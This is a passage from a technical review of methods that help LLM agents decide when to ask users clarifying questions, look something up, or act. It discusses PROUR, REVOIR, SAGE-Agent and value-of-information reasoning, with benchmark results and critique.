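Another way to identify a cause is to remove it and see what changes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compares several responses to the same question and attributes the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. It then tests these attributions by clarifying the questions. As expected, uncertainty fell most where it had been attributed to ambiguity and least where it had been attributed to missing knowledge. But in a run with Llama 3 8B, uncertainty in the ambiguous group fell by only 37%, from 1.87 to 1.18, so either most of it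 had another cause or the clarifications were incomplete.

An agent could apply the same test to the three cases. If it opens the booking and the probabilities shift to one action, a fact was missing. If they stay at 50/50, the agent has ruled out that fact as the cause, but it still can't tell whether both actions are good or the model is confused.

### How well PROUR works

PROUR also has to decide what to ask. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes a question either to the customer or to a verifier, which is a language model that can look things up but can't change anything. Li and colleagues trained the question writer with the reward

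R = ℓ(target | conversation, question and reply) − ℓ(target | conversation).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The target is the customer's true goal when the model asks the customer a question, and the reference solution's next tool call when it asks the verifier. The average reward rose from about zero to 0.7 during training. On a natural-log scale, a reward of 0.7 means that a question and its reply made each token of the target about twice as likely (e^0.7 ≈ 2). The simulated customer used in training answered vague questions such as "Anything else?" with "No, that's all", so the model could gain little by asking them.

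The other models in the system were also small, all copies of Qwen3-8B. The table gives success rates on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the prompted router version, a language model simply chooses whether to ask, check or act. The last two versions before PROUR can use only one kind of question.

| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
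| Prompted router | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Only asks the customer | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only checks the world | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

PROUR has the best average and takes the fewest steps, but it leads the prompted router by only 2.4 points. Chance could explain that lead, because the standard error of a difference between two such averages is roughly 3 points, even with three runs per task. The version that only checks did slightly better than PROUR on the airline tasks but worse than the ordinary agent on the shop tasks.

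With PROUR's routing and an untrained Qwen3-1.7B writing the questions, the average was 22.5%. Training that model raised the average by 5.7 points, more than twice the gain from replacing the prompted router with the calculated split.

The system also helped larger agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 37.1% of tasks by itself and 48.2% with PROUR, but it reached 46.9% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the questions. The routing model was apparently still Qwen3-8B in this test, so the system measured the uncertainty of a smaller model, not of the agent that had to act. None of the agents came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeds in more than 80% of τ-bench runs without such a system. Nobody has shown that splitting uncertainty this way helps a model of that strength.

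On three domains of τ³-bench, PROUR averaged 29.0% without further training, compared with 26.3% for the prompted router. In the airline domain, however, the prompted router scored higher, with 36% to PROUR's 30%.

### Did it choose the right source?

Success rates show only indirectly whether PROUR identified the source of the uncertainty, so Li and colleagues also labelled 240 steps from airline tasks by whether the correct choice was to ask, check or act. PROUR's F1 score, averaged over the three choices, was 0.74, and the prompted router's was 0.54.

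A lead of 20 points is substantial, but the labels are open to dispute. GPT-5.5 wrote them using fixed rules, and Li and colleagues corrected them by hand. Under those rules, a missing order number or email address is a reason to check the world, even when the agent can only get it by asking the customer. The prompted router was told to ask for anything that only the customer can answer, so it may have lost points for following its instructions.

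The rules also label asking as correct when a customer says "I don't care" or "surprise me" and only the choice between options remains. An agent that picks an option, as the customer suggested, is marked wrong. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether a method recognises equally good actions, and it would penalise one that did.

The rules may also partly explain why PROUR's routing score was 20 points higher than the prompted router's, but its success rate was only 2.4 points higher. Better agreement with these labels evidently does not produce a proportionate increase in completed tasks.

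### New thresholds for each model

PROUR's scores depend on how widely a model spreads its probability, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing every pair of values on a grid against 240 labelled steps from shop tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the best thresholds were 0.25 between goals and 0.20 within goals. For GLM-4-32B, they were 0.20 and 0.08.

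When GLM-4-32B served as both the agent and the routing model, it succeeded in 33.3% of tasks with Qwen's pair of thresholds and 37.0% with its own. Its own thresholds were lower, so it sought information more often and took about four more steps per task.

The split also takes a lot of computation. Each decision requires 30 model calls: 5 to propose goals, 20 to suggest actions and 5 to score them. When PROUR ran the split at every step, a task took almost 12 minutes on average. Limiting it to 16 splits per task cut this to about 9 minutes without reducing success (29.4%, compared with 28.2% without a limit). Li and colleagues suggest that repeated questions add redundant evidence once the agent has resolved the main doubts. Another possible explanation, based on the three cases, is that an agent with two equally good options can keep checking without getting closer to a decision.

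### Having the model name the source

A language model could also state the source of its uncertainty directly, which would take much less computation. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 650 questions that models couldn't answer as given, because each was ambiguous, came without a necessary document or was too hard for the model. The model had to choose between asking the user, searching for documents and reasoning for longer.

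The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, while always asking the user would have been right in 38%. The models too often attributed their uncertainty to the user's question. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those that were too hard. In one example, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the search returns a document about London. The model might then ask, "Are you referring to London?"

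These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But the errors are informative because the models had detected that something was wrong and still chose the wrong source. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model write out its question before deciding where to send it. If the question has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would fit, it should ask the user. If the question merely repeats the original, the model probably hasn't understood the task and should think further.

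### Two scores instead of one

Matsnev also relies on what the model states, but lets it express doubt about the request without having to identify the source of its other doubts. At each step, in a single call, the model first rates how incomplete the request is, then chooses an action and states its confidence in that action. A request score of 0 means that nothing is missing, 0.5 that the request leaves open a choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or more, the model has to ask for clarification.

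To test the method, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks. In WebShop, a request for a black leather bag might lose "black" and "leather". In ALFWorld, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about such a task, it received the original request and could continue. The comparison agents could also ask, but they stated only their confidence in the action. In the "kept" columns, agents' earlier confidence statements stayed in the transcript, as they also did for agents that gave two scores. The figures are F1 scores for asking about incomplete requests but not complete ones.

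| Model | WebShop, one score | WebShop, one score kept | WebShop, two scores | ALFWorld, one score | ALFWorld, one score kept | ALFWorld, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
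| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The second score helped in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. But half the requests are incomplete, so an agent that asked about every request would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The average with two scores is about the same on ALFWorld and much lower on WebShop, where only GLM-4.7 did better than an agent that always asks. With this share of incomplete requests, F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly, so the comparison favors constant asking, but it still shows that the scores in the table are modest.

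In WebShop, GPT-OSS-120B's published rates with two scores imply that it asked about 37 of 44 complete requests but only 12 of 47 incomplete ones. Agents with one score were also wrong more often than right in nine of the ten WebShop conditions. Asking at random would have been right about half the time, so the agents must have been reacting to something more common in complete requests. A detailed request may often match nothing the agent finds in the shop, whereas almost any bag satisfies a request for a bag. If so, the agents were asking because of what they found in the environment, while the test scored their questions as judgements about the request.

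### Thresholds and side effects

The results also depend on the threshold, the request score at which the agent has to ask. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced GPT-5.1's F1 on ALFWorld from 0.64 to 0.07, because it then asked about only 4% of the incomplete requests. The same change raised DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88. Averaged over the five models, a threshold of 0.25 was slightly better than 0.5 on both benchmarks, and 0.75 was clearly worse.

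When the threshold on WebShop rose from 0.25 to 0.5, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked for clarification on about 70% of the incomplete requests, up from 58%, and GLM-4.7 on about 83%, up from 64%. If their scores had stayed the same, the higher threshold could only have made them ask less. Some of the increase may be chance, as each condition had 100 tasks. The instructions also tell the model the threshold, so it may adjust its score to justify asking. The score would then partly reflect a decision the model had already made, so it would not be purely a measure of uncertainty.

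The second score made little difference to average task success, but GPT-5.1 did worse on two of the three standard benchmarks. Its success rate was 19% on copies of real websites and 26% on WebShop, compared with 32% on both with a single score that didn't stay in the transcript. It did slightly better on ALFWorld. Matsnev found that in failed runs, the model often wrote at length about whether the request was complete but gave only a brief reason for its action.

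Better detection didn't lead to more completed tasks either. On the ALFWorld version, average success across complete and incomplete requests was 41% with one score that wasn't kept and 37% with two. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 54% to 23%. On the WebShop version, both averages were about 10%. This is surprising, because an agent that asked about an incomplete request immediately received everything it needed. Losses elsewhere apparently offset any gains from the missing details.

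### What the two methods need and can distinguish

The table compares PROUR with Matsnev's two scores. The entries on how they respond are based on each method's rules, because neither set of experiments tested every case.

| | PROUR | Two stated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per decision | 30 | 1 |
| Requires token probabilities | Yes | No |
| Preparation | Labelled steps for each model's thresholds, and training for the question writer | None with the default threshold |
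| Ambiguous request | Asks if the sampled goals lead to different actions | Asks if the model rates the request as incomplete |
| Missing fact about the world | Checks if the model wavers between actions | States lower confidence at best, with no rule for what to do next |
| Several equally good actions | Usually checks, sometimes asks | Can act if the model judges that any option will do |
| Confident mistake | Acts | Acts |

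Of the two methods, only PROUR sends the agent to look something up. In Matsnev's method, low action confidence could come from a missing fact, a hard task or several good options, and the agent does the same thing in each case. But PROUR's split needs token probabilities, which leading models often don't provide, so a developer may have to run it on a smaller open model and assume that the leading model is uncertain about the same things.

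The stated scores have an advantage with the indifferent customer, because Matsnev's instructions tell the model to consider whether a real user would "genuinely be satisfied with ANY valid option" or has an unstated preference. The entropy of the actions can't make this distinction, since it measures how the model spreads its probability rather than what the user values. After PROUR has found high uncertainty within goals, an agent could ask itself the same question and skip the check if any of the options would do.

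Neither benchmark can show whether this would work. Li and colleagues' rules label a customer's indifference as a reason to ask. Matsnev's tests count every removed detail as something the agent should ask about, so an agent that responds to "put a mug somewhere" by putting it on the nearest shelf is scored as having missed a gap. To find out whether agents can recognise equally good options, researchers would need tasks in which the user doesn't mind, mixed with tasks that look the same but depend on a preference or a missing fact.

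## When should an agent ask, check or act?

An agent that has worked out that its uncertainty is about what the customer wants can ask the customer, but the question may not be worth the customer's time. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a way to judge this, called the value of information. It is how much better a result the agent can expect if it learns something before acting than if it acts at once.

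### What a question is worth

Suppose a customer has written "please sort it out" about Friday's flight, and the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that they want to change the ticket and a 0.3 probability that they want to cancel it. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one −20. A question costs 1, because it takes up the customer's time. If the agent acts at once, its better option is to change the ticket, which is worth

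0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

on average. (Cancelling would be worth −11.) If the agent asks and the customer answers reliably, it always takes the right action, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent should ask.

Now suppose the agent can undo a wrong change at a cost of 2. It can change the ticket, wait to see whether the customer objects, and cancel if they do. This is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4,

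which is slightly better than asking. The agent is exactly as unsure as before, but a mistake has become cheap.

The second result holds only if nearly all customers notice the mistake while the agent can still undo it. If a fraction n of customers do, acting first is worth 1 + 8.4n, so it beats asking only when n is above 95%. Asking is also worth less if people misread the question. If one reply in ten is wrong and the agent can't undo anything, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 1 = 6, still far more than acting at once.

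The same calculation applies to checking. Suppose the agent doesn't know which reservation the customer means, 80% of customers have only one flight on Friday, and a database lookup has a penalty of 0.1. Looking first and asking only if there are two flights gives an average penalty of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, compared with 1 for asking straight away. PROUR always deals with doubts about the customer's goal first, but here the agent should start with the lookup because it will usually make the question unnecessary.

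### Why not ask until the agent is sure?

A common alternative is to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. In the flight example, the right threshold depends on the loss from a mistake. If the agent can't undo a mistake, it should act without asking only when one option has a probability above 29/30, about 97%. If it can undo any mistake for 2, it should never ask, because the likelier of two options always has a probability of at least 50%. A fixed threshold of 90% would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

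Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested how much this matters in practice. They had a language model estimate the probability of each possible user intent and predict the replies to several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The agent asked the question with the highest expected gain after its cost, and acted once no question was worth asking. In one test, the agent had to identify an animal for a reward of 1 or a patient's disease for a reward of 10. The alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions or to stop at a certain level of stated confidence, and the researchers tuned both separately for each question cost. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently totals over many games:

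| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method scored highest at the three lower penalties for asking, without any tuning. At the highest penalty, it scored below 0, which was the score of an agent that never asked. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain, so barring bad luck it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The model therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

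The method is described as parameter-free, but someone still has to set the rewards and the penalty for asking a question. A game already defines these values, whereas an airline would have to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one wrongly cancelled ticket. Using a confidence threshold instead would still involve that decision, but only implicitly.

An agent can instead ask the question with the highest information gain, meaning the largest expected drop in entropy. In the flight example, asking "change or cancel?" removes 0.88 bits. If the customer is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, asking about the seat removes a full bit, so this agent asks about the seat first. But if the loss from a wrong seat is only 1, guessing loses 0.5 on average, which is less than the loss from asking.

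*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this quantity to train tool-using agents, rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Because the measure covers only the goal, it doesn't reward questions about other things. But it also doesn't account for how much a difference in goals matters, such as whether it changes the whole task or only the choice of seat.

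### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to requests in ordinary language and allows for users who correct mistakes. The paper's system, REVOIR, builds on the assistance game, a model of a helper that doesn't know its user's goal. REVOIR needs no training, because a language model supplies every estimate. A question such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" is ambiguous because the answer is different for the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and a television version.

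1. The model proposes up to five things the user might mean and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights. Say the 1947 film gets 0.6, the remake 0.3 and the television version 0.1.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 against each meaning. "Edmund Gwenn" gets 1 for the 1947 film and 0 for the others, so the value of answering now is 0.6.
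3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a user with each of the possible meanings, updates the weights and drafts a new answer. "Which version?" leads to the right answer every time, so it is worth 1 minus the cost of the messages.
4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of answering now also includes what the agent could gain from a second attempt.
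5. REVOIR asks if the best question is worth more than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

For the fourth step, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight:

value of acting = value now + (1 − largest weight) × (expected value after a correction − its cost).

In the example, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 if there is no penalty for the correction. Asking is also worth 1 at best, and REVOIR acts when the two values are equal. So it asks which film the user means if its answer is final, but answers straight away if the user can reply "no, the remake".

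The user sets a word budget for the agent's messages and another for their own, such as 100 and 50 words. The penalty for length is zero for messages within the budget and rises to 1 at twice the budget.

This treatment of corrections suits a conversation, where a wrong answer does little harm. In the flight example, a wrong cancellation that the agent can't undo is worth −20, even if the customer then corrects the agent. The general model allows for such losses, but the experiments with corrections didn't include any.

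### REVOIR's results

CondAmbigQA is a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and an answer for each meaning. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini played the user, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain. The ordinary agent reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask.

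| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Correctness, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
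| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Majority vote of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 0.552 |

An agent that never asked scored 0.495, and one that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so all the methods fall within a narrow range. When answers were final, REVOIR beat REIGN at every word budget. But the ordinary agent did about as well as REVOIR when it asked a similar number of questions. The majority vote scored highest, but it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at its largest budget.

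REVOIR's clearer benefit was that it needed less input from the user. When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions as before, while every other method in the table asked about as many or more. Questions and corrections combined also fell at six of the seven word budgets, but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the smallest.

The simulated user may have inflated the number of corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulator on 72, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected.

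With two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct final answers than the ordinary agents, which asked very little. GPT-5.4-mini also asked less when it reasoned more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it at five levels of reasoning effort, and above "low" it asked hardly any questions. Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with other models, which they attribute to the models using the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the question. This fits the results, but the experiment didn't examine what the models were reasoning about.

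One weakness of the test is that its scoring doesn't penalise long answers, so covering every meaning of a question is a good strategy. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the methods that could ask questions. Its reply to the question about Santa listed five actors from five productions. Some users would be happy with such a list, but an agent can't cover two meanings of a request by both changing and cancelling a ticket.

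ADAPT tests agents on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk. REVOIR, running on Llama 3.1 70B, satisfied 51.5% of the preferences of users whose profiles were in the benchmark's training set and 49.5% for new users. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, these figures rose to 58.8% and 56.0%. A model trained to ask questions in this benchmark reached 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR with examples also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 points. An agent that always asks can do worse because a question helps only if the agent asks about the right thing and uses the reply.

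REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, while the other agents could also ask while cooking, so the comparison was if anything unfair to REVOIR. The figures for the other agents come from the paper that introduced ADAPT, not from a new run under the same conditions.

### Two questions that are useful only together

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, which can make an agent give up too early. Suppose an economy passenger can cancel only if they are insured and ill, and each condition independently has a probability of one half. A justified cancellation scores 10, a forbidden one −20 and a refusal 0, and each question subtracts 1.

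If the agent learns that the passenger is insured, there is still a 50% chance that they are not ill. Cancelling would then be worth −5, so the agent would refuse, just as it would have without asking. The first question therefore looks worthless on its own. But if the agent plans to ask about the illness whenever the passenger turns out to be insured, the plan is worth 0.25 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is better than refusing. An agent that looks one step ahead misses this unless it considers asking about both facts in one message. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation, since the agent has to imagine replies to replies. Even looking one step ahead, REVOIR used four to eight times as much text per question as the ordinary agent.

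### SAGE-Agent: which blank to fill in

An agent that works through tools can do the calculation with less computation, because each tool call has a known set of parameters. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called SAGE-Agent. A language model first drafts the possible tool calls and marks the values it doesn't know. The certainty of each call is the product of the certainties of its parameters. A parameter the model has filled in counts as 1, an unfilled one with k possible values as 1/k, and an unfilled one with unlimited possible values as 0.0001.

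Say the customer wants to move to Saturday, has two reservations, and could fly in any of three cabins. There are six possible calls, each with a certainty of 1/6. For each question, SAGE-Agent divides the calls into groups according to the possible answers, adds up the highest certainty in each group, and subtracts the highest certainty overall:

value of a question = Σ (best certainty in each group) − (best certainty now).

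A question about the cabin is worth 3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3 and one about the reservation is worth 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6, so the agent asks about the cabin first. It subtracts 0.5 from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same blank, so a second question about the cabin would score below zero. The agent stops asking when a call is certain enough, when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the best call's certainty, or when it has used up its questions.

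The method can use facts about the environment to avoid asking questions. In one example, the user says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts called Alex. Only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means.

All mistakes count the same in this calculation. Most customers would rather end up in the wrong cabin than have the agent move the wrong reservation, yet the agent asks about the cabin first because the cabin has more possible values. The method also treats all values of a blank as equally likely, even if the customer has flown economy for ten years.

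Suri and colleagues present the method as cleanly separating what the user has left unspecified from what the language model is unsure about. This separation depends on the model leaving unspecified details blank. If the model makes up a date, the method treats the date as certain and the agent doesn't ask about it.

In ClarifyBench, a test the researchers made for this purpose, SAGE-Agent had to edit documents, control a vehicle, trade stocks, plan travel and manage files. On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o produced these results:

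| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Prompted to anticipate ambiguities | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Agent with a description of each tool's blanks | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The paper reports the improvement as 7–39% relative to the other methods' scores, or 4 to 17 percentage points. Compared with the strongest alternative, SAGE-Agent's reduction in questions is more impressive than its gain in correct calls. It still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was complete, although the ideal number in that case is close to zero.

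Suri and colleagues also used the certainty scores in training. They tested the models on When2Call, which measures how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone raised it to 55.0%, so the certainty scores added about 10 percentage points. They added about 18 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. These results are the best of three training runs.

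### If every possible answer leads to the same action

An agent can sometimes skip the probabilities altogether. If one action is best whatever the customer's answer turns out to be, no answer can improve the result, and the question is worth nothing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule with three branches:

- **Act** if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have.
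- **Ask** if the agent could satisfy each possible preference, but no single action suits them all.
- **Relax** if no action meets the requirements. The agent then proposes the smallest permitted change to them.

In their example, four people have to share an apartment, and they want the one whose lowest ranking by any of them is as high as possible. Their full rankings are:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
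|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Apartment A wins because nobody ranks it below third, while every other apartment is someone's last choice. Suppose the agent is missing one of person 1's comparisons. If it doesn't know whether person 1 prefers A or C, it should act, because the answer affects only whether A is second or third on that person's list, and A wins either way. If it instead doesn't know whether person 1 prefers A or B, it has to ask, because a preference for B would make A that person's last choice and B would win.

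For the third branch, the group sets a maximum rent of 7,000 and a maximum commute of 18 minutes. Apartment D is cheap enough but 52 minutes away, C is 18 minutes away but costs 10,000, and the other two exceed both limits. No apartment meets both limits, so asking more about members' preferences can't help. The agent should propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 and taking C, or accepting a 52-minute commute and taking D. Similarly, when no Saturday flight fits a customer's budget, an airline's agent can suggest a higher budget or a Sunday flight. It can't offer to relax the airline's rules, so someone has to specify which changes the agent may suggest.

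The rule works for the indifferent customer, a case where PROUR's entropy scores failed. If two Saturday flights suit the customer equally well, the agent can book either. The rule is less useful when no single action suits every possibility, because it ignores how likely each possibility is and how much trouble a question causes. An agent that is 99.9% sure the customer wants to change the ticket would still have to ask, even if it could easily undo a mistake.

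Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 puzzles about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching pairs. The agent should act in half of them and intervene in the other half, by asking a question or proposing a change. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between acting and intervening in 92.6% of the puzzles, and 303 of its 321 errors were in puzzles where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 chose correctly in 87.2%, and 468 of its 551 errors were of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened needlessly in 11.3% of the puzzles where it should have acted and failed to intervene in 5.5% of those where intervention was needed.

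In HiL-Bench and LHAW, by contrast, many agents asked too little. Those agents had to notice missing information on their own during long tasks, whereas the prompt in these puzzles states what is unknown and offers asking as an option. Models may therefore have trouble both noticing that information is missing and recognizing when it doesn't matter. Telling them to ask more often addresses only the first problem and could make the second worse.

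A more promising remedy is to have the model work out the consequences of each possible answer. On a subset of 2,160 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt specified exactly what each kind of response had to contain. It reached 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. With the same changes, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. Reminding the models that they could intervene had little effect.

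These puzzles are much simpler than real requests. Each has a finite list of actions and a single source of uncertainty, so a program can calculate the correct branch. A program can't do this for a request like "sort it out", because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want.

### Early and late answers

In the calculations so far, a question is equally useful whenever the agent asks it. In a long task, an agent that waits to ask may build on a wrong guess, but it may also find the answer by itself.

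In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They gave agents 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW, removed their ability to ask questions, and supplied the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model took on the same task with complete instructions. In two further conditions, the agent either had the complete instructions from the start or never got the missing information.

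The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded, with the number of task-model combinations in brackets.

| Test and missing information | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
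| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% marks. Information about inputs, such as where to find the data, was less valuable at first and lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how many actions depend on the missing information. Every step depends on the goal, so an agent that wrongly assumes it should produce JSON builds everything around that format. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database, and what it learns remains useful.

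The explanation is reasonable, but the groups are small. The drop from 78% to 50% is a drop from 14 to 9 successes among 18 combinations, which cover fewer than 18 separate tasks. The runs on MCP-Atlas were also only 6 to 20 actions long, so "10%" nearly always meant after the first action. In TheAgentCompany, the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference, perhaps because agents failed most of those tasks even with complete instructions.

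The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Its results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. When a constraint was missing, agents succeeded in 68% of cases if they learned it at the 90% mark and in 56% if they never did. Late information about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. The clearest support for the claim comes from inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded in 25% of cases with information at the 90% mark and 33% without it, but with 28 combinations that is a difference of two or three cases.

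In theory, free information can't hurt an agent that always chooses its best available action, because the agent can ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for a fixed set of actions. If late information harms a real agent, the agent must be using it badly. In an office task described by Gulati and colleagues, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and they sometimes introduced rounding errors when converting the finished tables. Agents that repair code can usually rewrite what they have done, which may be why late information remained useful on SWE-Bench Pro. Being able to undo a mistake also changed the agent's best choice in the flight example.

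Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the prompt told the models that critical information might be missing and to use the question tool to get it. Without that instruction, they would probably have asked less often.

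Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asked at the best time, especially about goals. But they base the best time to ask about goals mainly on MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany. On those tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 10% mark did no better than agents that never learned it, so the study can't show that GPT-5.2 lost anything by waiting.

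## Can one model cover the request, the world, the actions and the model's own errors?

An agent deciding when to ask about a goal is usually also uncertain about other things, such as the booking and the rules. Most of the methods described so far measure one of these uncertainties or score each separately. In principle, an agent could instead use a single probability distribution over every combination of what the customer wants, what the facts are and which actions are valid. It would also allow for the chance that the language model behind the probabilities is wrong.

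### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose a customer wants either to change Friday's flight or to cancel it. The ticket is either flexible, which allows changes, or basic, which doesn't, and the airline lets customers cancel both kinds. People who expect their plans to change tend to buy flexible tickets, so the agent's belief might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Flexible | Basic | Total |
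|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to change | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wants to cancel | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Taken separately, the wish and the fare each have an entropy of 1 bit, which suggests 2 bits of uncertainty in total. The four combinations together have only

−2 × 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 − 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.47 bits.

The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information, the average amount that the fare reveals about the wish.

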